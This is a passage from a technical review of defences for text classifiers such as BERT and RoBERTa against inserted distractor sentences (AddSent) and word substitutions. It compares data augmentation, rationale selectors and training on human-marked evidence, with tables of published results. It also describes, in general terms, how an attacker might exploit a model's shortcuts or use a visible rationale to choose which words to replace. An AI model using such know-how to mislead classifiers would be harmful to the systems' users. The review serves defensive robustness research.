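Adversarial data augmentation, the standard defence against a known attack, also trains on attacked examples but needs no selector or token labels. The developer adds attacked copies of the training examples, with their correct labels, to an ordinary classifier's training data. This doesn't change the model's architecture or add computation at test time, so a selector is worth using only if it does better.

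With one attacked copy $A(x)$ of each example $x$, the loss is

$$\ell = -\log q(y \mid x) - \log q(y \mid A(x)),$$

where $q$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label $y$. Training therefore rewards the model for giving the same correct answer with and without the attack sentence, however it gets there. Suppose the model labels the attacked Bayern document "refuted" with a probability of 0.95. The loss on that copy is only 0.05, so training has little left to correct, even if the model is right for a bad reason, such as distrusting whatever sentence comes last. Attack-token supervision would still penalise the selector for every token of the inserted sentence that it kept.

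In one MultiRC passage, all five of Susan's friends come to her party, and she sends each of them a thank-you card. The model must judge whether "5" is the right number of cards. The attack adds the sentence "6 thank-you cards did helen send". In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a BERT classifier trained with augmentation wrongly answered "false", although it had trained on an attacked copy of every example. The model with attack-token supervision ignored the added sentence and answered "true". The augmented classifier was also misled by the sentence about Tete and Basel, which the selector removed.

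### Two shortcuts

Jia and Liang tried augmentation when they introduced AddSent. They took BiDAF, one of their sixteen models, and trained it from scratch on SQuAD plus one raw attack sentence per example, without crowdworkers to correct the grammar. These are the F1 scores:

| Test set | Clean training | With attacked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Clean paragraphs | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
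| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Despite the apparent success in the first two rows, changing two details of the attack reduces the gain from 35.6 points to 4.9. The modified attack, AddSentMod, puts the sentence at the start of the paragraph instead of the end and takes its fake answers from a different list, so a question about a person gets "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean".

AddSentMod changes both details at once, so it can't show which matters more. Wang and Bansal (2018) separated them in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, using a stronger version of BiDAF and training data in which a fifth of the examples were attacked. Their training set, AddSentDiverse, varies both details by putting the sentence at a random place and taking each fake answer from the correct answers to other SQuAD questions of the same type.

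| Training data | Clean | AddSent (at the end) | At the start | At a random place | At the start, new fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| With AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

For the model trained on AddSent, moving the attack sentence to the start of the paragraph lowers performance by 27.6 points, and also changing the fake answers lowers it by another 5.1. The model therefore relies much more on avoiding answers in the last sentence than on avoiding particular fake answers. Both shortcuts work in training because the last sentence of an attacked paragraph never contains the answer, and a fake answer such as "Jeff Dean" is hardly ever correct. AddSentDiverse removes both regularities, since the attack sentence can appear anywhere and a phrase that is fake in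 one example is correct in another.

Varied training lowers the score by 2.6 points on the original AddSent, where the shortcuts help, and raises it by 17 to 30 points on the three variants. Jia and Liang's experiment therefore shows a weakness in one set of attacked examples more than in augmentation generally.

Wang and Bansal made small further gains by marking each word in the question or paragraph that has a synonym or antonym in the other. This raised the AddSent score to 78.9 and the clean score to 84.5. In 46 of the remaining errors, the model answered from the inserted sentence. Another 88 could not have been fixed by any filter, because the model also got those questions wrong without an attack.

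A selector could learn the same shortcuts. If the attack sentence always came last, the selector could fit the token labels perfectly by marking the last sentence as inserted. Zhang and colleagues insert the attack sentence at random places for both methods, so neither can use its position.

### One copy or ten

Zhang and colleagues trained some ordinary classifiers with one attacked copy of each example and others with ten. The table gives clean and attacked scores, with human-rewritten sentences for SQuAD. The last two columns show how far the attacked score for attack-token supervision is above that of the one-copy classifier and that of the better of the two augmented classifiers.

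| | One copy | Ten copies | Attack-token supervision | Lead over one copy | Lead over the better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MultiRC | 67.3 → 61.6 | 66.2 → 65.9 | 69.6 → 66.2 | 4.6 | 0.3 |
| BERT, FEVER | 88.5 → 84.8 | 86.3 → 84.5 | 87.1 → 87.7 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| BERT, SQuAD | 86.0 → 80.4 | 82.2 → 78.0 | 86.5 → 83.1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| RoBERTa, MultiRC | 84.4 → 82.9 | 83.5 → 82.1 | 85.2 → 85.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
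| RoBERTa, FEVER | 93.2 → 92.7 | 93.5 → 93.2 | 93.4 → 93.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| RoBERTa, SQuAD | 92.9 → 90.4 | 89.9 → 86.9 | 93.3 → 91.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mean | 85.4 → 82.1 | 83.6 → 81.8 | 85.9 → 84.5 | 2.35 | 1.55 |

Attack-token supervision outperforms augmentation in all six cases, but only slightly. Adding one attacked copy of each training example raises the attacked score by an average of 8.0 points over training on clean text alone, while attack-token supervision raises it by 10.4. Augmentation therefore achieves more than three quarters of the selector's gain. It fails to help only for BERT on MultiRC, where it lowers the attacked score by a point.

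Comparing against the better of the two augmented classifiers slightly favors augmentation, because the better one is chosen using the test results. But a developer could easily try both, so 1.55 points is probably closer to the practical benefit than 2.35.

The lead over the one-copy classifier is also smaller for the stronger model, averaging 1.3 points for RoBERTa and 3.4 for BERT. Augmentation leaves RoBERTa with less to recover, and the lead might well shrink further in later models.

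Ten copies narrow the average gap between clean and attacked scores from 3.3 points to 1.8, but only because the clean score falls by 1.8 points while the attacked score falls by 0.4. BERT on FEVER is typical, with its gap halving from 3.7 points to 1.8 as both scores fall. BERT on MultiRC is the one clear exception, since its attacked score rises by 4.3 points and its clean score drops by only 1.1.

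With ten attacked copies of each document, only one in eleven training examples is free of attack sentences. The copies may also add little new information, because the rules that generate AddSent sentences allow limited variety.

### When the attack gives the answer away

On the raw AddSent sentences for SQuAD, which come straight from the rules, the ranking is reversed. These are the F1 scores for BERT:

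| Test set | One copy | Ten copies | Attack-token supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean paragraphs | 86.0 | 82.2 | 86.5 |
| AddSent, raw sentences | 93.3 | 95.9 | 88.3 |
| AddSent, rewritten by people | 80.4 | 78.0 | 83.1 |
| AddOneSent, rewritten by people | 81.9 | 79.7 | 84.1 |

With ten copies, BERT scores almost 14 points higher on attacked paragraphs than on clean ones. If it ignored the inserted sentence completely, it would score the same on both, so it must be getting something useful from that sentence.

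Zhang and colleagues think that the useful part is the fake answer, which the rules make by altering the correct one. In their example, "Dallas Cowboys" becomes "Michigan Vikings". A model could exploit this in three steps:

1. Find the sentence that mirrors the question most closely, which is usually the attack.
2. Take the phrase that stands where the answer should be, "Michigan Vikings".
3. Return the phrase elsewhere in the paragraph that resembles it most, "Dallas Cowboys".

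Ordinary augmentation encourages the classifier to use the attack as a clue rather than ignore it, because the loss depends only on the final answer. Attack-token supervision discourages this by training the selector to remove the clue, although some of it seems to get through.

Relying on the clue may also partly explain why ten copies lower clean scores, since clean paragraphs don't contain it. Compared with one copy, ten copies lower clean scores by 3.8 and 3.0 points on SQuAD, and by at most 2.2 points on MultiRC and FEVER, where the model doesn't have to extract an answer.

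The clue is much weaker when people rewrite the sentences, because the wording no longer matches the question as closely. Jia and Liang's fake answers also come from a fixed list, so "Jeff Dean" shows that the answer is a person, but not which one. The one-copy classifier scores 12.9 points lower on the rewritten sentences than on the raw ones, and the ten-copy classifier scores 17.9 points lower. Attack-token supervision loses 5.2 points, so it scores higher than both on the rewritten sentences.

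The rewritten sentences test a defence better, because a real attacker has no reason to include a disguised version of the correct answer. An attacker could also exploit the model's habit. For example, if the question asks which team won, the inserted sentence could name a fictional team that resembles the loser. Zhang and colleagues didn't test such sentences, but a model that follows the three steps above would presumably return the losing team.

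### Is the comparison fair?

The rationale model is about twice the size of the classifier it is compared with, and it takes longer to train and run. The extra size didn't help when both models were trained only on clean paragraphs. But a larger ordinary classifier might make better use of attacked examples, and the comparison doesn't include one as large as the rationale model.

Zhang and colleagues also used the large version of RoBERTa, which has about 354 million parameters. Trained with one attacked copy per example, this ordinary classifier scores 82.9, 92.7 and 90.4 under attack on the three datasets. The BERT rationale model, with 220 million parameters, scores 66.2, 87.7 and 83.1. RoBERTa's better pretraining also contributes, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of size alone. But someone with computing power to spare should probably switch to a stronger base model before adding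 a selector. Training compute is a weaker argument against the selector when the alternative is ten attacked copies per example, because the selector uses only one.

The rationale models also had settings to tune that an ordinary classifier lacks, and Zhang and colleagues chose the best of sixteen combinations. If the sixteen differed only by chance, the best would be expected to score about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean on the development set. Only part of that advantage would carry over to the test set, and less to attacked text, but the effect favours the rationale model.

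Attack-token supervision also requires the position of every inserted token. With real attacks collected from users, someone would have to mark the inserted text by hand, while augmentation would need only the correct label.

Small leads are hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues trained each model once. In *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2021) trained their RoBERTa models four times each, and the standard deviation between runs was about 0.1 points on clean SQuAD and 0.3 to 0.4 on a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Attacked scores may vary more than clean ones. Leads of 0.2 or 0.3 points could therefore easily be chance, while leads of 2 points or more are probably real.

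Instead of repeating the training, Zhang and colleagues ran a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two trained models question by question. It can show that two particular models differ on this kind of question, but not that a second training run would put them in the same order. For attack-token supervision against the stronger augmented classifier, the results were:

- BERT on FEVER: $p = 8.1 \times 10^{-13}$
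- RoBERTa on MultiRC: $p = 9.4 \times 10^{-4}$
- RoBERTa on FEVER: $p = 0.18$, which is not significant

For BERT on MultiRC, the paper's significance test used a model trained on human evidence instead of attack tokens, so the 0.3-point lead from attack-token supervision has not been tested for significance. The paper omits SQuAD on the grounds that the test is incompatible with F1, although a signed-rank test can handle paired differences of varying size.

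Some of the scores printed beside these results differ from the main ones. For RoBERTa on MultiRC, the one-copy classifier has 84.8 instead of 82.9, which would cut the lead from 2.2 points to 0.3. For RoBERTa on FEVER, the two scores are swapped, which would put the ten-copy classifier 0.2 points ahead. If both corrections were right, the mean lead over the better augmented classifier would be about 1.2 points.

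The 84.8 is probably a slip, since the same number appears in the row above it. It also fits badly with the p-value. The test depends on the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Even if the test set had contained all 32,088 MultiRC examples, a 0.3-point lead could give $p = 9.4 \times 10^{-4}$ only if the models' answers differed on fewer than 3% of them. That is unlikely when each model gets about 15% wrong, and the real test set is smaller, so the limit would be even lower. The difference between the two FEVER scores isn't significant, so their order hardly matters.

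### Labels without a mask

Attack-token supervision adds token labels and a mask to augmentation. Zhang and colleagues did not train the two models needed to separate the two effects: a classifier that learns to label inserted tokens but still uses the whole text, and a selector that trains on attacked examples without token labels.

Chen and colleagues come close to the first of these with augmented rationale training (ART), which uses random Wikipedia sentences as decoys. They applied it to VIB and to a full-context BERT with an extra layer that labels each sentence as evidence or not. ART trains this layer to reject the decoys, but the BERT model still uses every sentence for classification.

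| | FEVER | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|
| Full-context BERT with evidence labels | 91.9 → 77.1 | 71.5 → 64.0 |
| The same with ART | 91.8 → 78.7 | 69.3 → 64.8 |
| Rise in attacked score | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Rise for VIB with ART | 4.4 | 1.9 |

VIB gains more than twice as much as the full-context model from the same decoys, even though the full-context model has a larger gap to close on both datasets. A version of VIB that also learns from marked evidence, which makes it a closer match for the full-context model, gains 4.7 points on FEVER and 2.0 on MultiRC. On MultiRC, the full-context model's gap shrinks mostly because its clean score falls by 2.2 points.

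This is decent evidence that the mask itself matters. Both tasks in the full-context model share the same BERT network, but the classification doesn't have to depend on the sentence labels, so a sentence can still influence the answer even if the model has learned that it isn't evidence. With a mask, rejecting the sentence removes it from the predictor's input.

The evidence is partial because VIB also has a second BERT network and ART uses unrelated sentences instead of AddSent ones. An ordinary classifier benefits much more from AddSent examples. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, training with one attacked copy raised BERT's attacked score on FEVER by 5.9 points, compared with 1.6 for the decoys here. Across the two studies, a full-context model seems to need training examples that resemble the attack, while a selector can learn a good deal from random text. If that holds up, it is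 a better argument for selectors than a lead of one or two points on a known attack.

### Changing word vectors instead of adding text

Another kind of adversarial training doesn't need to know the attack. It leaves the words alone and slightly changes the vectors that represent them. For a text with word vectors $v$, training solves

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(v+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

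The inner part finds the change $\delta$, no larger than $\epsilon$, that raises the loss $L$ the most. The outer part adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to keep the loss low despite this change. An exact search would take too long, so a common approximation takes one step of length $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, $\delta = \epsilon\, g/\lVert g\rVert$, where $g$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the vectors.

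In *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2019) applied adversarial training to BERT, along with a variant that can use unlabelled questions. The AddSent score rose from 61.0 to 63.5 and the clean score from 91.4 to 92.4. They concluded that the method improves the model in general but helps little against attacks like AddSent.

Their 2021 study found a somewhat larger effect with RoBERTa-base. The standard method raised the AddSent score from 59.7 to 63.2. A new version, which applied one change to every occurrence of a word in the passage and a separate change to every occurrence in the question, raised it to 64.7. The clean score rose from 91.5 to 92.3, still almost 28 points above the AddSent score. By comparison, adding one attacked copy per example raised the AddSent score of Zhang and colleagues' BERT model by 17.6 points.

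The small gain makes sense because training on altered vectors keeps the output steady when words change slightly, while AddSent exploits models that are already too stable. The method does improve clean scores, and it could be combined with augmentation or a selector.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Augmentation alone produced one of the highest AddSent scores in a recent study. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh trained ELECTRA-base on 80% clean and 20% attacked examples, which raised the share of exactly correct answers from 68.90% to 88.43% under AddSent and from 85.46% to 89.97% on clean SQuAD. The remaining gap between the AddSent and clean scores is 1.5 points, so a selector would have very little left to gain.

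There is reason to doubt these numbers, however. AddSent's test examples come from SQuAD's development set, and Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh don't explain how they kept training and test questions apart. One of their training mixtures contains 10,570 clean examples, exactly the size of that development set. Training on test questions would explain why the clean score rose so much, but not why the smaller ELECTRA model's clean score fell from 78.16% to 62.85% with the same proportions. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh attribute the difference to the small model's limited capacity.

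They also tried a more explicit training signal that doesn't involve a mask. For each question whose answer is a name, date or similar item, they collected up to five other items of the same type from the paragraph. They then added the loss

$$-\log \frac{e^{S_{\text{correct}}}}{e^{S_{\text{correct}}} + \sum_i e^{S_i}},$$

where $S_{\text{correct}}$ is the model's score for the correct answer and $S_i$ its score for each wrong candidate. This tells the model which phrases to reject, whether or not they come from an attack. The AddSent result rose by another 1.5 points to 89.89%, but the doubt about the test questions applies here too.

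In another experiment, they added four more kinds of distractor, such as negated statements and misleading numbers. This lowered the AddSent result by 3.1 points for the small model and 2.3 for the larger one, and they concluded that variety had limited benefit. But AddSent results alone can't show how much variety helps. In Wang and Bansal's experiments, variety also lowered the AddSent result, by 2.6 points, and its large benefit appeared only when they changed the attack.

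Adding more attacked copies also has limits against other attacks. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, trained BERT on film reviews and one to four attacked copies of each. Their attacks altered words and characters instead of inserting sentences. Robustness improved at first and levelled off at around three or four copies.

In larger language models, the benefits of such training may not carry over to new conditions. *Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation* (2025) studies models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Training with irrelevant documents made them more robust to the same kind of noise, but it did not necessarily help when the number of documents grew from 5 to 20, when the system stopped reranking them by relevance, or when the subject area was new.

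The experiments on mathematics problems by Yang and colleagues (not the group that altered word vectors) are more encouraging, because the benefit did extend to new kinds of problem. Models trained only on problems with irrelevant statements were also more robust than models trained on clean problems or a mixture of the two.

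## Training the selector on evidence marked by people

Human-evidence supervision doesn't require examples of the attack, unlike attack-token supervision and adversarial data augmentation. FEVER and MultiRC already include the evidence that annotators marked, and a selector can learn to reproduce those marks from clean documents. This training is meant to make it ignore an attacker's sentences too. For example, someone checking when FC Bayern Munich was founded would mark "FC Bayern was founded in 1900" and ignore an attacker's sentence about a club in Leverkusen, so a selector that chooses as people do should also ignore that sentence.

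The trouble is that human evidence resembles the claim, and so does the attack. Suppose that in clean documents, 90% of the sentences that closely match a claim are evidence. If the selector gives them all the probability $p$, its average loss is

$$-0.9\log p - 0.1\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.9$. The selector can reach this value without checking which club the sentence is about, because in clean documents it is nearly always the right one. "DYNAMO Leverkusen Cologne was founded in 1998" matches the claim just as well, so it also gets a probability of about 0.9.

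### VIB with human evidence

Chen and colleagues tested this with a model they call VIB-sup, which is VIB with one more term in the loss:

$$\ell_{\text{VIB-sup}} = \ell_{\text{VIB}} - \gamma\sum_i z_i^*\log p_i.$$

Here $z_i^*$ is 1 if annotators marked sentence $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a weight. A marked sentence with a selection probability of 0.3 adds 1.2 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.1. VIB-sup keeps the same share of the text as VIB, and neither trains on attacks. The table gives scores on clean and attacked text, with the gap in brackets.

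| | VIB | VIB-sup | Change in clean score | Change in attacked score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 87.8 → 82.6 (5.2) | 90.2 → 81.4 (8.8) | +2.4 | −1.2 |
| MultiRC | 65.4 → 63.6 (1.8) | 68.7 → 63.7 (5.0) | +3.3 | +0.1 |
| SQuAD | 77.1 → 56.5 (20.6) | 86.5 → 56.5 (30.0) | +9.4 | 0.0 |

The gap grows on all three datasets, which supports Chen and colleagues' conclusion that human evidence does not improve robustness. But a larger gap doesn't make VIB-sup the worse model. On MultiRC and SQuAD, the gap grows only because the clean score rises. On FEVER, VIB has the better average score only if more than $2.4/3.6$, or 67%, of the inputs contain an attack.

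The rationales show why the better clean scores don't carry over to attacked text. On clean MultiRC passages, VIB-sup has a gold rationale F1 of 36.1, compared with 15.8 for VIB. But it also lets through 58.7% of the attack sentences, compared with 35.8% for VIB, and its gold rationale F1 falls to 22.7 under attack. Agreement with human evidence on clean text therefore doesn't show which of the two selectors blocks more attacks.

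On SQuAD, VIB-sup loses 30 points under attack, even though it seems to find the evidence nearly every time. Chen and colleagues report a gold rationale F1 of 99.5 on clean paragraphs and 97.8 under attack. A selector that keeps 70% of a paragraph can't score that high against a single marked sentence, so these figures probably measure how often the rationale included the answer sentence. If so, the predictor almost always received that sentence, yet VIB-sup still loses slightly more than full-context BERT (28.1 points).

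Chen and colleagues' breakdown of the attacked FEVER inputs, with the attack at the start, also covers VIB-sup. Adding up the categories gives:

| In the rationale | VIB | VIB-sup | VIB with ART | VIB-sup with ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked evidence | 66.1% | 88.0% | 71.4% | 88.9% |
| Attack sentence | 56.3% | 88.2% | 9.2% | 29.6% |

VIB-sup selects the attack sentence about as often as the real evidence, as we would expect if it had learned to select sentences that resemble the claim. Better access to the evidence makes up for some of the harm. In this breakdown, VIB-sup classifies 84.9% of the attacked inputs correctly and VIB 83.0%, the reverse of their order in the main results. The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. An average of 81.4% over both positions would put VIB-sup at about 78% with the attack at the end, yet Chen and colleagues report that attacks at the start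 do more harm. The 1.2-point loss on FEVER is therefore weak evidence that training on evidence marked by people makes a selector less robust.

Human evidence helps more when combined with the random Wikipedia decoys of augmented rationale training (ART). VIB-sup with ART scores 90.0 on clean FEVER and 86.1 under attack, and 70.3 and 65.7 on MultiRC. Its scores under attack are close to those of VIB with ART (87.0 and 65.5), and its clean scores are 2.4 and 4.5 points higher. Its average score therefore exceeds that of full-context BERT once 8% of the inputs are attacked on FEVER and 13% on MultiRC. For VIB with ART, the thresholds are 25% and 66%.

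This is the best trade-off of any model that Chen and colleagues tested on these two datasets, and it requires no knowledge of the attack. But even with the decoys in training, VIB-sup still lets through three times as many attack sentences as VIB does.

### A selector that concentrates the attack

Zhang and colleagues trained their own selector on token-level labels from human annotators. The loss is the same as for attack-token supervision, but the label $r_t$ is 1 only for tokens the annotators marked as evidence, so the selector also learns to drop unmarked text. They trained the first version only on clean documents. SQuAD is missing from these results because it has no human-marked evidence.

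| | Ordinary classifier | Human evidence alone | Change in attacked score | Inserted tokens let through | Original tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MultiRC | 68.6 → 62.6 | 70.0 → 64.4 | +1.8 | 87.5% | 8.2% |
| BERT, FEVER | 88.2 → 78.9 | 88.0 → 76.7 | −2.2 | 66.7% | 17.8% |
| RoBERTa, MultiRC | 82.6 → 76.5 | 84.0 → 74.9 | −1.6 | 92.4% | 12.6% |
| RoBERTa, FEVER | 93.5 → 83.0 | 94.1 → 85.7 | +2.7 | 60.0% | 12.2% |

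The attacked score rises in two cases and falls in the other two, with an average change of 0.2 points. The changes follow no clear pattern by model or dataset, and with one training run per model, chance could explain much of the variation.

The selector's choices are much more consistent. It keeps 60% to 92% of the inserted tokens and only 8% to 18% of the original ones, so an inserted token is roughly four to eleven times as likely to reach the predictor. In a MultiRC passage of 336 tokens with an attack sentence of ten tokens, the attack makes up about 3% of the input. BERT's selector keeps about 28 original tokens and 9 inserted ones, so the attack makes up almost a quarter of what the predictor receives.

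Zhang and colleagues also attribute the attack's success to its resemblance to human evidence. As Chen and colleagues print it, VIB-sup's extra loss term penalises the selector for missing marked sentences but not for choosing unmarked ones. That omission doesn't explain VIB-sup's weakness, because Zhang and colleagues' loss penalises both errors and the attack still gets through. Penalising the selector for choosing unmarked text can't help much if none of the unmarked text in training looks like the attack.

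### Human evidence and attacked examples together

To remedy this, Zhang and colleagues trained a second version with one attacked copy of each example added to the training set. The selector still learned to keep the marked evidence and drop everything else, which now included AddSent sentences.

| | Attack-token supervision | Human evidence and attacked examples | Inserted tokens let through | Original tokens kept |
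|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MultiRC | 69.6 → 66.2 | 70.5 → 69.4 | 9.5% | 14.4% |
| BERT, FEVER | 87.1 → 87.7 | 87.5 → 87.5 | 0.5% | 24.4% |
| RoBERTa, MultiRC | 85.2 → 85.1 | 85.0 → 82.5 | 32.1% | 15.6% |
| RoBERTa, FEVER | 93.4 → 93.4 | 93.4 → 93.4 | 0.1% | 23.0% |

(The last two columns are for the model with human evidence.)

When training includes attacked examples, the selector lets through far less of the attack. On FEVER, attacked scores are practically the same with human evidence as with attack-token supervision. On MultiRC, human evidence is 3.2 points better for BERT and 2.6 points worse for RoBERTa. Averaged over the four combinations of dataset and model, the attacked scores are 83.2 with human evidence and 83.1 with attack-token supervision.

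BERT's 69.4 on MultiRC is higher than even the ordinary classifier's clean score of 68.6. Its lead over the classifier trained on ten attacked copies is significant in a question-by-question test ($p = 1.0 \times 10^{-4}$), but Zhang and colleagues report no such test against attack-token supervision. RoBERTa's 82.5 is slightly below its 82.9 with plain augmentation, so the selector and the human marks brought it no benefit over augmentation alone.

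RoBERTa's selector on MultiRC also lets through the largest share of inserted tokens of the four, 32.1%, compared with 6.0% under attack-token supervision. An inserted token is still twice as likely to get through as an original one. If each attack that gets through does as much harm as it does to an ordinary classifier, the expected loss is $0.321 \times 6.1 = 2.0$ points, close to the actual 2.5. It is unclear why this selector learned to reject the attack so much less well than the other three.

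Human evidence has a clearer advantage in producing shorter rationales. On MultiRC, BERT's selector keeps about 48 of the 336 original tokens when trained on human evidence, close to the 52 that annotators marked on average, but about 331 when trained on attack tokens. A person can read 48 tokens and see what the prediction is based on. Zhang and colleagues call this a concession to interpretability and doubt that it justifies the cost of collecting human evidence for robustness.

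A short rationale is also less useful as an explanation if an attacker can change it. Zhang, Kong and colleagues used attacks that change the rationale but not the prediction, and found that training on evidence marked by people made explanations more susceptible to them.

### What a strict selector leaves out

Zhang and colleagues examined the BERT models' mistakes on MultiRC. The model with attack-token supervision correctly answered the question about Susan's thank-you cards, which requires knowing how many friends came to the party and that each of them got a card. The selector trained on human evidence and attacked examples left out the attack, but it also left out the number of friends. The predictor then wrongly rejected "5".

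This kind of mistake is common enough to show up as a bias toward answering "false" when the selector trained on human evidence misses something important. The selector recovers 57.6% of the evidence that people marked, whereas attack-token supervision recovers 98.6%. MultiRC is a hard test for this selector because its questions require several sentences. If the selector found each of two necessary facts independently 57.6% of the time, it would find both only $0.576^2$, or 33%, of the time. Real facts aren't independent and token recall isn't the same as finding a fact, but the calculation shows how quickly the losses can add up.

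Leaving text out can also help. The model with attack-token supervision got the question about the Picts wrong, but the selector trained on human evidence dropped the misleading genuine sentence. It let part of the attack through, but the predictor still answered correctly, apparently because that part alone was not enough to mislead it.

These gains and losses seem to balance. The model that misses over 40% of the marked evidence scores 70.5 on clean MultiRC data, slightly higher than the 69.6 of the model that misses almost none. Much of the missed evidence may be redundant, or BERT may be unable to use it.

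Closer agreement with annotators isn't associated with better answers either. The model's gold rationale F1 averages 53.9 on questions that it gets right and the augmented classifier gets wrong, and a slightly higher 56.2 on questions that both get wrong.

### Explanation-guided training

Much of the later work on human evidence does without a selector. In explanation-guided training, an ordinary classifier uses the whole input, and an extra loss compares its explanation with the human marks:

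$$\ell = \ell_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, d(E(x), e).$$

Here $\ell_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss, $E(x)$ gives each token a score for how much it contributed to the output, $e$ is the marked evidence, and $d$ measures the difference between $E(x)$ and $e$. A common choice for $E$ is attention, the weights BERT uses to combine information from different tokens. Unlike a mask, these scores don't remove anything, so a token with a score near zero can still affect the output through another path in the model.

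Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, found that this happens in practice. They trained a RoBERTa-style model on film-review sentences and tested it on other kinds of review. They measured agreement with human marks by AUC, which is 100 if all marked words rank above all unmarked ones and about 50 if the order is random.

Guiding the attention in the top layer raised that layer's AUC from 35.6 to 78.6. But the AUC barely changed, from 58.5 to 58.4, when measured by a method that traces each word's contribution through the whole network. The model had learned to produce the right attention scores while still using much the same words as before. Its scores on new kinds of review still rose by 0.2 to 2.1 points, so the improvement must have had some other cause.

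When Ferreira and colleagues forced the model to rely on the marked words throughout the network, F1 fell from 94.4 to 91.1 on reviews like those in training and by 1.5 to 2.5 points on the new kinds of review. This is a problem for the original hope, even without an attack. The model either only appears to follow the human evidence or follows it and loses useful information.

In hate speech detection, training on human marks similarly made a classifier's explanations look more like people's, but it doesn't seem to have made the classifier depend more on the highlighted words. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, trained one attention head of a BERT text classifier to match the marks. The share of explanations that overlapped well with the human ones, measured as an F1, rose from 0.13 to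 0.54. Accuracy was almost the same, at 69.6% compared with 69.0% for an ordinary BERT. Removing the highlighted words lowered the model's confidence by 0.42, slightly less than the 0.45 for ordinary BERT.

Accuracy gains from human evidence are also unreliable across tasks. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) used this evidence to guide the attention of four small language models on 14 text tasks. Depending on the model, the average score rose on six to eight of the tasks. Based on the reported percentages, only about 10 of the 56 model-task combinations improved consistently over three runs. The clearest success was BERT on recognising arguments about unfamiliar topics, where F1 rose by 14%. On hate speech, counting every word that any annotator had marked mostly worked better than counting only the words that all had marked, which fits the problem of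 strict selectors missing necessary facts. Neither Kamp and colleagues nor Ferreira and colleagues tested attacks.

Collecting more ordinary examples may be a better use of annotators' time. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?* (2025) used 99,125 pieces of human-marked evidence as extra training examples for models that read pathology reports. These extra examples helped when there were plenty of reports and gave inconsistent results when there were few, and adding more reports worked better than adding the marked evidence.

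In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) compared two ways of training on evidence marked by people. They probably worked with images, since they distinguish the foreground from misleading cues. Losses that constrain the explanation raised average accuracy by at most 1.6 points and mainly made the explanations look better. Using the marked evidence to create new training examples raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 points. They conclude that agreement with human evidence alone can't show whether the training worked. The same holds for the selectors above, where attacked examples did far more than the human marks to keep the attack out of the selected text.

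Some methods with similar names use no evidence marked by people. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement and Explanation Guided Training* (Li, He and colleagues, 2023) guides a text classifier's attention with the model's own estimates of which words matter, and also trains the model on small changes to word vectors. The paper mainly measures how accurately the explanations reflect the model, so its results don't show whether the method keeps out inserted text.

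The most direct test under attack uses images. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, a different group from the one that built VIB-sup, combine an explanation loss with training on slightly altered pixels. Instead of human marks, their guide is a greyscale copy of the image, on the theory that contrast picks out objects. They then removed each part in turn. Averaging their results over four sets of wildlife photographs gives these accuracies under attack:

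| Training | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% |
| Without adversarial training | 21.5% |
| Without the explanation loss | 52.3% |
| Full method | 50.1% |

Most of the robustness comes from adversarial training, and adding the explanation loss to it slightly lowers accuracy under attack. On clean images, human-marked regions were a better guide than the greyscale copy, raising accuracy on one unfamiliar dataset from 39.0% to 45.4%, but there is no accuracy figure under attack for the version trained with human-marked regions.

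## Substituted words and attacks on the selector itself

Every attack on a selector described so far adds text and leaves the original words in place. If $A(x)$ is the text $x$ with a sentence inserted, some mask $z$ removes exactly that sentence, so that $z \odot A(x) = x$, and the selector only has to find that mask. No such mask exists when an attacker replaces or deletes original words.

Suppose an attacker changes "The room was spotless" in a hotel review to "The room was speckless", and the classifier treats the rare synonym as criticism. The selector can't restore "spotless", because it can only choose among the words in its input. If it keeps "speckless", the predictor gets a misleading word, and if it drops "speckless", the predictor gets only "The room was", which contains no evidence about cleanliness.

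At best, a mask can reduce the text to its unchanged words. That may be enough for a long review that makes the same point several times. But attackers pick the words that influence the output most, and often change many of them. In one test on film reviews averaging 217 words, the TextFooler attack changed 10% of the words, or about 22 per review. A selector that dropped all 22 would probably remove much of the evidence.

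A short rationale could make substitution attacks easier. The beer reviews average about 143 tokens, and VIB keeps 10% of those tokens, or about 14. If an attacker replaces three tokens and the selector keeps all three, they make up 2% of the review but 21% of what the predictor receives. Anyone who can see the rationale also knows which words to replace. Neither of the two main studies tested this.

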